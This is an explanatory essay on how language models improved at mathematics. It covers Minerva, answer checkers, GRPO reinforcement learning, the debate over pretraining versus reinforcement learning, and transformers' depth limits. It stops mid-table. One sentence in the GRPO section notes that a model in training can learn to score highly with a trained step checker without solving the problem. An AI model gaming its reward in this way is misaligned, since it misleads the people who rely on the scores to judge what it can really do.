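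Some correct answers came with faulty or incomplete reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems, 20 from each difficulty level. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with these flaws was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest. They estimate that the overall share was 8%. Not counting those solutions would lower the model's single-solution score of 27.6% by about 2 points. The rates for each level are rough because so few problems were checked.

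Dyer and Gur-Ari attributed about half of the wrong answers to calculation mistakes and half to reasoning mistakes. In one calculation, the model wrongly cancelled a square root on both sides of an equation. In a basketball problem, it worked out the number of free throws at the fourth practice but gave that as the answer for the first. Larger models made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Lewkowycz and colleagues picked out 216 problems on which the two smaller Minerva models each gave one answer clearly more often than any other, but only one model's answer was right. The larger of the two, with 62 billion parameters, was right on 201 of them.

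### In what sense did scaling solve it?

Adding parameters alone did not solve MATH in 2022, but scaling in the broader sense of using more data and computation with the same kind of network reached 50% accuracy. Dyer and Gur-Ari write that people often expected progress to require major advances in network design or training, outside tools such as a program that runs code, or "a more profound paradigm shift". Minerva needed none of these. It's harder to say whether Hendrycks and colleagues were wrong to call for new algorithms, because chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting are new methods, though very simple ones.

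Much of the extra computation was used to answer problems. In the 2021 tests, GPT-3 could write at most 20 tokens per problem. Minerva could write 64 solutions of up to 512 tokens each, or 32,768 tokens in total, and the most common final answer was chosen by voting. On MATH, voting among 64 solutions already gave 97% of the accuracy that a much larger number would give. Voting works only when solutions end in a short answer that a program can compare, so it's of little use for proofs.

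Minerva often produced the right answer to a problem, but not as its most common answer. With 256 attempts per problem, the 62-billion-parameter model reached the right answer at least once on 84.5% of MATH problems, but its most common answer was right on only 43.4%. Some of the rare right answers came from faulty reasoning. Allowing for these, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that the model found a sound solution to more than 68% of the problems. A reliable way to recognise those solutions would have raised its score by about 25 points without a larger model.

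## What did reinforcement learning add, and what did better pretraining add?

Reinforcement learning made language models reliable at problems they had solved only occasionally. It accounts for much of the progress in contest mathematics from 2023 to 2025, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. The loss then fell quickly in 2026, and the models began to settle open problems. Better pretraining probably helped, but other parts of training were improving too, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

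### Checkers before reinforcement learning

Minerva would have scored much higher with a reliable way to recognise its correct solutions, and OpenAI worked on that problem first. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people judge about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions. They trained one checker on these judgments and another only on whether each solution's final answer was right. For each of 500 MATH problems, each checker then picked the attempt it rated highest out of 1,860. The step checker's picks were right 78.2% of the time and the answer checker's 72.4%, compared with 69.6% for majority voting.

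Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the check to train the model that writes the solutions, which the work described above left unchanged. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which had learned by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI also reported that accuracy kept rising as it spent more computation on reinforcement learning and as it let the model think for longer, but it didn't publish the algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own algorithm in January 2025, with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

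### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. One round of training works like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions, picking tokens partly at random. Three end in 47. Four end in 53 because they count the multiples of 15 twice, and one ends in 46 after a slip in subtraction.
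2. A program compares each final answer with 47 and gives a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375.
3. The program works out how much better or worse than the group each solution did. This number is called the advantage.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters so that every token in the three right solutions becomes a little more probable and every token in the five wrong ones a little less.

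The advantage of solution i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r_i is its reward and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, here 0.484. Each right solution gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77. DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on a problem, whereas GRPO uses the group average for this.

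A cap keeps each update small. If the cap is 20% and a token in a correct solution had a probability of 0.30, raising that probability above 0.36 brings no further benefit in that round. Training then moves on to new attempts and other problems.

The formula reinforces rare successes most strongly. If only one of the eight solutions had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. But if all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one right solution in only about 8% of groups of eight. At a success rate of one in a million, it would almost never get one. So this kind of training depends on a base model that can already solve some of the problems occasionally.

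The reward is also crude because every token in a solution gets the same advantage, even tokens in a faulty step that didn't make the answer wrong. Checking each step, as Lightman and colleagues did, would give more precise feedback. DeepSeek tried step checkers and gave them up, partly because a single step is hard to define, and partly because a model in training can learn to get high scores from a trained checker without solving the problem. A program that only compares the model's final number with the correct one is much harder to exploit in this way.

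### What DeepSeek's training achieved

DeepSeek first applied the method to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any worked solutions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with a single attempt, and to 86.7% with a majority vote among 64 attempts. The model's average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to re-examine its steps, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for either. The finished R1, which also learned from some example solutions, scored 79.8% on the AIME and 97.3% on the 500-problem sample of MATH.

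Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that DeepSeek's base model already wrote passages questioning its own work before reinforcement learning. They also traced part of the growth in solution length to a flaw in the training algorithm, GRPO. It averages over the tokens of each solution, so the penalty per token for a wrong solution of 2,000 tokens is a quarter of that for one of 500. Training therefore somewhat favors long wrong solutions over short ones. With a corrected formula, wrong answers grew less and accuracy did not fall.

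The choice of base model mattered a lot. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the AIME after DeepSeek trained it with the same sort of reinforcement learning. Another copy, fine-tuned on solutions written by R1, scored 72.6%. Qwen could evidently learn to solve those problems, but it learned far more from the larger R1's solutions than from its own trial and error.

### Did the training create the ability?

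Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only draws out those it gained in pretraining. If it only draws them out, it should not take a model beyond the base model's abilities, and further progress in mathematics would have to come from pretraining.

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for the second view in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did much better. As k rose into the dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. Given enough attempts, the base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models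 could solve.

Two imaginary models show how the curves can cross. On each attempt, the first has a 2% chance of solving any problem on a test. The second has a 90% chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first scores 2% and the second 72%. With 256 attempts, the first scores over 99% and the second 80%. Reinforcement learning could turn something like the first model into something like the second by narrowing it to a few approaches, so that it stops trying the unusual ones that some problems need.

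Two other experiments from 2025 suggest that the ability was already there. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and, without further training, changed how it picked its solutions. Their method repeatedly rewrites parts of a solution and favours versions to which the model gives a high overall probability, rather than picking one probable token at a time. Accuracy on the MATH sample rose from about 50% to 75%, compared with about 79% after reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues found that the same model improved by 21 points with random rewards, which can't teach any mathematics, and by 29 points with rewards based on the right answers. Random rewards mostly failed on models from other families, however, so this result may be better evidence about Qwen than about reinforcement learning.

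### When guessing looks like ability

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability when answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random in that range would have a 23% chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. MATH answers are even easier to guess because many are small whole numbers. A program guessing at random among the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 would solve nearly all the problems with answers in that range within 128 attempts. This gives a base model with varied answers some advantage over a trained model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

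Guessing doesn't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues checked for it by reading some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems those models had solved, and found that most of these problems had at least one right answer reached by valid reasoning. They also saw the curves cross on programming tasks, where guessing is almost useless because a program has to pass a set of tests.

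Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning may explain a good part of this result in mathematics. Later in 2025, Wen and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* with a stricter count that requires both the answer and the reasoning to be right. They used another language model to judge the reasoning. On recent AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning kept its lead over its base model under this count, even at 1,024 attempts. But the judge can mistakenly approve faulty reasoning, and at that many attempts even a small rate of false approvals matters.

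### Longer training and combined skills

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. For *ProRL*, also published in 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. But on several mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, the success rate over many attempts stayed level or fell. The starting model had also learned from R1's solutions, so it wasn't a base model in the usual sense.

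Part of the disagreement is about what it means for an ability to be "already there". Suppose a proof needs ten unusual choices and a base model makes each of them with probability 0.1. It will make all ten about once in ten billion attempts. Suppose reinforcement learning on easier problems, each needing only one or two of these choices, then raises each probability to 0.9. The model will now find the proof 35% of the time. Each choice was already in the base model, so you could fairly say that training drew it out. But training also made a proof that was practically out of reach easy to find.

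In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model got better at combinations of three or more, which it had not practised. Reinforcement learning on single operations didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-operation problems. Because the tasks were artificial, the team could be certain that the combinations were new to the model.

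The evidence mostly favours Yue and colleagues for the short training runs that academics could afford, on contest problems and with models of up to 32 billion parameters. We shouldn't assume that the ceiling they describe applies to much longer runs, because a model that improves during training can start to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In either case, the base model determines where training can start.

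### Three years of nearly flat loss

OpenAI measures a model's loss before reinforcement learning, so its loss figures allow a rough comparison of pretraining and reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's November post, Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 on the company's code with fluent conversation, and GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 with productive use of chain of thought. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce "groundbreaking results" on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring them out.

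The individual points on OpenAI's chart fit this less well. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. In that time, models learned to solve most contest mathematics problems. GPT-4o scored 12% on the AIME, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved every problem on the 2025 AIME without tools. If the loss figures are a good guide to the gains from pretraining, nearly all of that improvement came from later stages of training and from longer answers.

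Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 scaling study, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Pretraining loss "does not depend on the second stage of training", notes Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures:

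| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt to improve on GPT-4o mainly by enlarging the model, gained 10 points on the index. The reasoning model o1 gained 15.5 points with no change in loss. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

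These figures come from an index of general ability, of which mathematics is only one part. For mathematics alone, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that an index of benchmarks began to rise faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. But three changes arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and written reasoning before the answer. Their effects are hard to separate even in principle, because o1 and R1 mainly learned to make good use of a long answer. A reasoning model would lose much of its advantage if it had to answer at once, and a base model would gain little from being allowed to write 10,000 tokens.

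### The fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats per token a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law, by contrast, if computing power grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be a little smaller than the last.

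How much the drop in loss matters depends on the irreducible loss of the code, which OpenAI doesn't know. If it is 0.6, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the loss that any model could remove. If it is 0.3, the same drop removed only a quarter. Pachocki expects that as models approach the irreducible loss, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

The timing of the break has a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that a new base model in about March 2026 then combined two years of research at once. On this account, much of the steep part is OpenAI catching up to where it would otherwise have been. Pachocki's post is compatible with this, since it attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing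 power, and only to a smaller extent to AI helping with the work.

Anthropic's record also supports the catching-up story. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year, and then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2026, or roughly 0.025 a year. Including the company's best unreleased model, at 0.225, makes the recent fall steeper, but the released models show nothing close to a sevenfold change. The two companies' loss levels aren't comparable, because each company uses its own test text and units. Still, a sevenfold speedup across the whole industry would probably have shown up more in Anthropic's results.

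### Is the break real?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and mentions two weaknesses in the data.

First, OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for that. If the new tokenizer needs 3% fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token rises, and GPT-4o's 0.904 is equivalent to 0.877 on the old scale. The improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.03 instead of almost nothing, so pretraining may have improved somewhat during the years when the loss looks flat. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall that began in 2026. It also doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 if all three use the same tokenizer.

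The second weakness is that the test set is small, which makes the averages noisy. But every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises all the scores together and mostly cancels out of the differences between models. I expect the small test set to add noise to the curve more than it changes the curve's shape.

The choice of text is probably a bigger concern. OpenAI tests on its own code because nobody outside has it, so models are unlikely to have trained on it. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* calls the internal codebase "a very good held out". But loss on code can fall because a company trains on more code, and the model's predictions of mathematics may not improve as much. The experiments with *The Pile* showed that changing the training text can even reverse which kind of writing is harder for a model to predict.

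METR also looked for the break in capability tests. According to 机器之心, the analysis estimates a 4- to 10-fold speed-up in loss but finds no acceleration of that size in the capability index. Either the loss overstates the change or the index lags behind it. The index could lag because it is built from benchmarks, most of which leave little room for improvement once a model has begun to solve open problems.

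### Better pretraining is not the same as more computing power

Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. These figures from Anthropic suggest that the fall in loss did not come from a return to scaling. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Computing power is still essential for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, but the size of the final training run has become a poor guide to the model's ability.

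Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the sources of improvement. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text, and trained models on combinations of the two. Newer text reduced the computation needed to do equally well on a set of fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times less than Anthropic's ceiling, so the ratio may be different at full size. The larger gain from text agrees with Minerva, where better mathematical text improved results more than a 60-fold increase in parameters did.

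The two stages are also becoming harder to separate. Companies can use a reasoning model to write solutions and include them in the next model's pretraining text, much as DeepSeek did on a small scale when it trained the Qwen model on such solutions. Pretraining can then improve the next model partly because of the earlier model's reinforcement learning.

### Does ability appear at particular levels of loss?

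Pachocki puts conversation at a loss of 0.99 and open problems at 0.76. This resembles the loss threshold that Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in their 2024 work on emergent abilities, which was about 2.2 nats per token for grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice exams. Their value can't be compared with OpenAI's because the text and tokenizer were different.

Du and colleagues tested whether loss is what matters by training models of several sizes on the same text. Models with equal loss did about equally well, whether they had reached it through size or through longer training. OpenAI's models don't provide a comparable test, because OpenAI has one series and has crossed each level only once, with different reinforcement learning each time. If equal loss meant equal ability there too, GPT-4o and o3 should have been about equally good at mathematics, but o3 was far better.

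A threshold is also much more convincing if somebody names it in advance. Pachocki concedes that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that not one person on Earth had predicted it. Mowshowitz adds that lower loss and better mathematics could go together because everything at these companies keeps improving. Pachocki has now predicted further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. If loss kept falling at METR's rate of 0.156 a year, a model would reach 0.70 after about two and a half months. Since the prediction doesn't specify the new abilities, it will be hard to tell whether it came true.

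I think the 2026 results needed both better pretraining and reinforcement learning. A strong base model can solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have almost the same loss, 0.250 and 0.248, but Fable 5.1 scores 4.7 points higher on the index, so training after pretraining evidently still added a good deal this year.

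### Tools and checkers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably comes from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verification, rather than from scaling up models. He was writing mainly about software tasks and Anthropic's Mythos model, but he expects the same techniques to work best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

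Tool use doesn't explain the gains in contest mathematics very well. OpenAI's models had no tools when they reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad and a perfect score on the AIME. Even in 2022, a calculator added less than two points to the largest PaLM model's score on grade-school problems. Tools also can't have produced the fall in pretraining loss, because a model can't run code or check results while predicting the next token of a file.

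Another of Epoch AI's measures, WeirdML, supports Marcus better. It is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Progress on it did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning may not have concentrated on such tasks, which would explain the result equally well.

Marcus has a stronger case about checkers, if their use in training counts. The program that compared eight answers with 47 is a symbolic checker, and R1 could not have been trained without a reward from something like it. Lean can do the same for proofs, which have no short answer to compare. Such a checker identifies which attempts succeeded, but the model has to produce the attempts, and after training it can often solve similar problems without the checker.

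## Can a transformer carry out long chains of exact steps?

A transformer can carry out long chains of exact steps if it writes them down, and by 2025 the best models could do more than a thousand in a row. It can't carry out an arbitrarily long chain before writing its next token, because the model applies the same number of layers to every token, however hard the problem is. Theorists know fairly precisely what this rules out. But many of the failures people blamed on the architecture turned out to come from training, or from making the model answer immediately.

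### A fixed number of layers per token

To produce one token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text. For position i, the model computes a score s_ij for each position j up to that point and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

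It then adds up the vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights, and a small network processes the result at each position separately. A longer text has more positions and so takes more total work, but the hardware can process all the positions in a layer at the same time. Only the layers have to run one after another, and the number of layers stays the same however long the text is.

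Suppose there are five different cups in a row and a list of 1,000 swaps, and you have to say where each cup ends up. Making the swaps in order takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. You can finish faster by merging neighbouring swaps into 500 combined rearrangements, then merging those into 250, and so on, which takes ten rounds if enough people work in parallel. But longer lists still need more rounds, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

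Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They proved that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it meets these conditions:

- It has a fixed number of layers.
- For an input of n tokens, each number inside it has on the order of log n bits.
- It answers straight after reading the input, without using any earlier output of its own.

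TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their size may grow with the input but their depth is fixed. Each gate tests whether at least k of its inputs are 1. The cup problem is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no such transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length. Under similar assumptions, Merrill and Sabharwal also show that such transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations or decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

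Most complexity theorists believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Another widely used assumption in this field came into doubt in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. Three leading researchers then began helping to organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Disproving that hypothesis would not imply that TC⁰ equals NC¹.

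A more practical weakness is that the theorem concerns exact solutions for inputs that are "large enough". Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a real transformer might solve short cases easily. If each layer could merge neighbouring swaps, 20 layers could handle a list of a million swaps. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), which also uses rearrangements of five items as a test, cautions that the theorem does not show why a model makes errors on inputs of a particular length.

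The theorem does not rule out multiplication or division. Complexity theorists have found circuits of fixed depth for both, although the circuits get larger as the numbers get longer. So a model of a given size would still fail on long enough numbers, but not because multiplication needs a long sequence of dependent steps.

### One multiplication, done two ways

Multiplying 347 by 682 takes nine products of single digits. They can be grouped by column:

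| Column | Products | Sum | With the carry added | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×2 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Tens | 4×2 + 7×8 | 64 | 65 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 3×2 + 4×8 + 7×6 | 80 | 86 | 6 |
| Thousands | 3×8 + 4×6 | 48 | 56 | 6 |
| Ten thousands and above | 3×6 | 18 | 23 | 23 |

The answer is 236,654. The carries move from right to left, but a model writes the leading digits first. If it has to answer at once, it must work out those digits before it has written down any of the carries.

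Some of the digits are still easy. Rounding to 350 × 680 gives 238,000, which is enough to get the first two digits, and the last digit depends only on 7 × 2. The middle digits are harder because they depend on more of the products, eight of the nine for the thousands digit. A transformer could compute all nine products in one layer, add up the columns in another and handle the carries in a few more. Multiplying three-digit numbers therefore doesn't need too many layers, but training has to find that arrangement.

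Here is the same calculation with written partial products:

> 347 × 2 = 694. 347 × 80 = 27,760. 347 × 600 = 208,200. 694 + 27,760 = 28,454. 28,454 + 208,200 = 236,654.

Each line requires only multiplying by one digit or adding two numbers. Once a result is in the text, the model can use it in the next line without working it out again.

The disadvantage is length. This solution has 25 digits to the right of the equals signs, and the same method takes about 1,200 for two 20-digit numbers. If a model has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each digit right, it has about a 98% chance of getting all of the short calculation right and about a 30% chance for the long one.

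### How writing steps lifts the limit

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can start from the result of the last one. A model that writes out a 500-token calculation runs through its layers 500 times. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the model's "effective depth".

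They proved how writing out steps helps with two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating expressions with nested brackets, such as (3 + 4) × (9 − 2 × 3), and solving systems of linear equations. They worked with remainders after division by a prime, which keeps the numbers small. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve problems of every size directly, without writing out steps, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. But five layers of a fixed width are enough to write out the solution to an expression of any length, one operation at a time, and four are enough for the equations.

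*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) extends this beyond particular tasks. With T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, even if its internal numbers have a fixed number of bits. In experiments on composing permutations and on repeated squaring, written steps greatly raised accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

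A transformer that writes its steps can also imitate a general-purpose computer, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved. Theorists usually represent a computer as a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. It never stores the tape itself. To find out which symbol the machine is about to read, it does the following:

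1. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was in the same position.
3. It takes the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model can write before answering. The table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

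| Tokens written, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | The cup problem and any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that takes a computer much longer than n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
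| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The positive results in the middle rows assume simplified attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the positions with the highest score, and a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers. The result in the last row also holds for the attention formula given earlier, which real models use.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even a small increase in the exponent, such as from n² steps to n^2.01 for an input of n tokens, lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. However, a polynomial number of steps can still be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n³ steps would be a billion tokens.

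### What training finds

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a million examples of each task. Three-layer models trained to write out the steps were almost perfect, even on systems of five equations, whose solutions run to about 500 tokens. Models trained only on the answers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, so it hadn't just memorised solutions of a certain length. Those expressions are only slightly longer, though, and other models have learned shortcuts that work at the lengths in their training data but fail on longer inputs.

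The best-known evidence of such shortcuts in large models is *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues (2023). They tested GPT-4 and its predecessors on multiplication, logic puzzles like "who owns the zebra?", and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but its accuracy was close to zero for longer ones. It did worse as the chain of dependent steps got longer, which Merrill and Sabharwal took as a sign that this kind of reasoning is hard for transformers.

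Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications, in some cases with every step written out. The model became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Its wrong answers often had the right first or last digits, which are the easy ones in the example above. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data instead of learning a general procedure.

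This was a fair description of those models, but later work showed that it was not a limit of the architecture. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained the smallest GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) on multiplication problems with written steps. They then deleted the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, until only the answers were left. The model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Ordinary training on answers could not get the same network past four-digit numbers.

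In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on answers, models with 2 layers and with 12 both got less than 1% of the problems right. They had learned a partial solution that didn't connect the distant digits needed to compute the middle of the answer. When the team also trained a two-layer model to keep track of an intermediate result, the running sum in each column, it got 99% right.

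Reasoning models also improved on these tasks without special training on them. When o1 came out in 2024, Deng found that it could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. On the 1,000 logic puzzles in *ZebraLogic* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o solved about a third and o1 about four fifths, though o1 also did worse on the largest puzzles. A model with access to a code interpreter can multiply numbers of any practical length.

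### Do errors compound until long outputs fail?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are "doomed". His argument is the one from the first section, with each token counted as a step. If each token has a probability e of spoiling the answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, so long answers should almost always be wrong. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

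Neither of the formula's assumptions holds for real solutions. Errors are not equally likely at every token, as Arbuzov and colleagues argued, and models recover from some of their mistakes, as Ko and colleagues found.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, so accuracy can fall faster than the formula implies. Sinha and colleagues found this effect using a task that tested execution without requiring planning or factual knowledge. They gave the model a table that assigned a number to each of a set of words, then a series of words, and asked it to keep a running total of the corresponding numbers. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B got the first step right almost every time, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

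Reasoning models, which were not thrown off by their earlier errors, could do far more steps in one go. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, failed after a handful of steps. With written reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. A model needs about 99.93% accuracy per step to have an even chance of getting 1,000 independent steps right, so e, the error rate per step, can become very small.

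A reliable check raises the chance of success more than a smaller e does. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. If each line had a 99.999% chance of being right and no errors could be corrected, the chance of getting every line right would be less than one in 10⁵⁶. But Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the model can then try again, so an error delays the proof but doesn't ruin it.

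LeCun's argument is stronger where no such check exists. A model that reviews its own prose may miss a mistake it made while writing, especially if it gave the wrong token a probability close to 1.

### Puzzles that grow longer

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which presents evidence that reasoning models break down on long problems. They used four puzzles that they could make larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involved jumping checkers and rearranging blocks.

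The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but had failed completely by about ten. Giving it the algorithm hardly helped. Near the size at which they failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

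Part of this collapse is what you would expect from a small, steady error rate, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose that a model gets every move right 99.5% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
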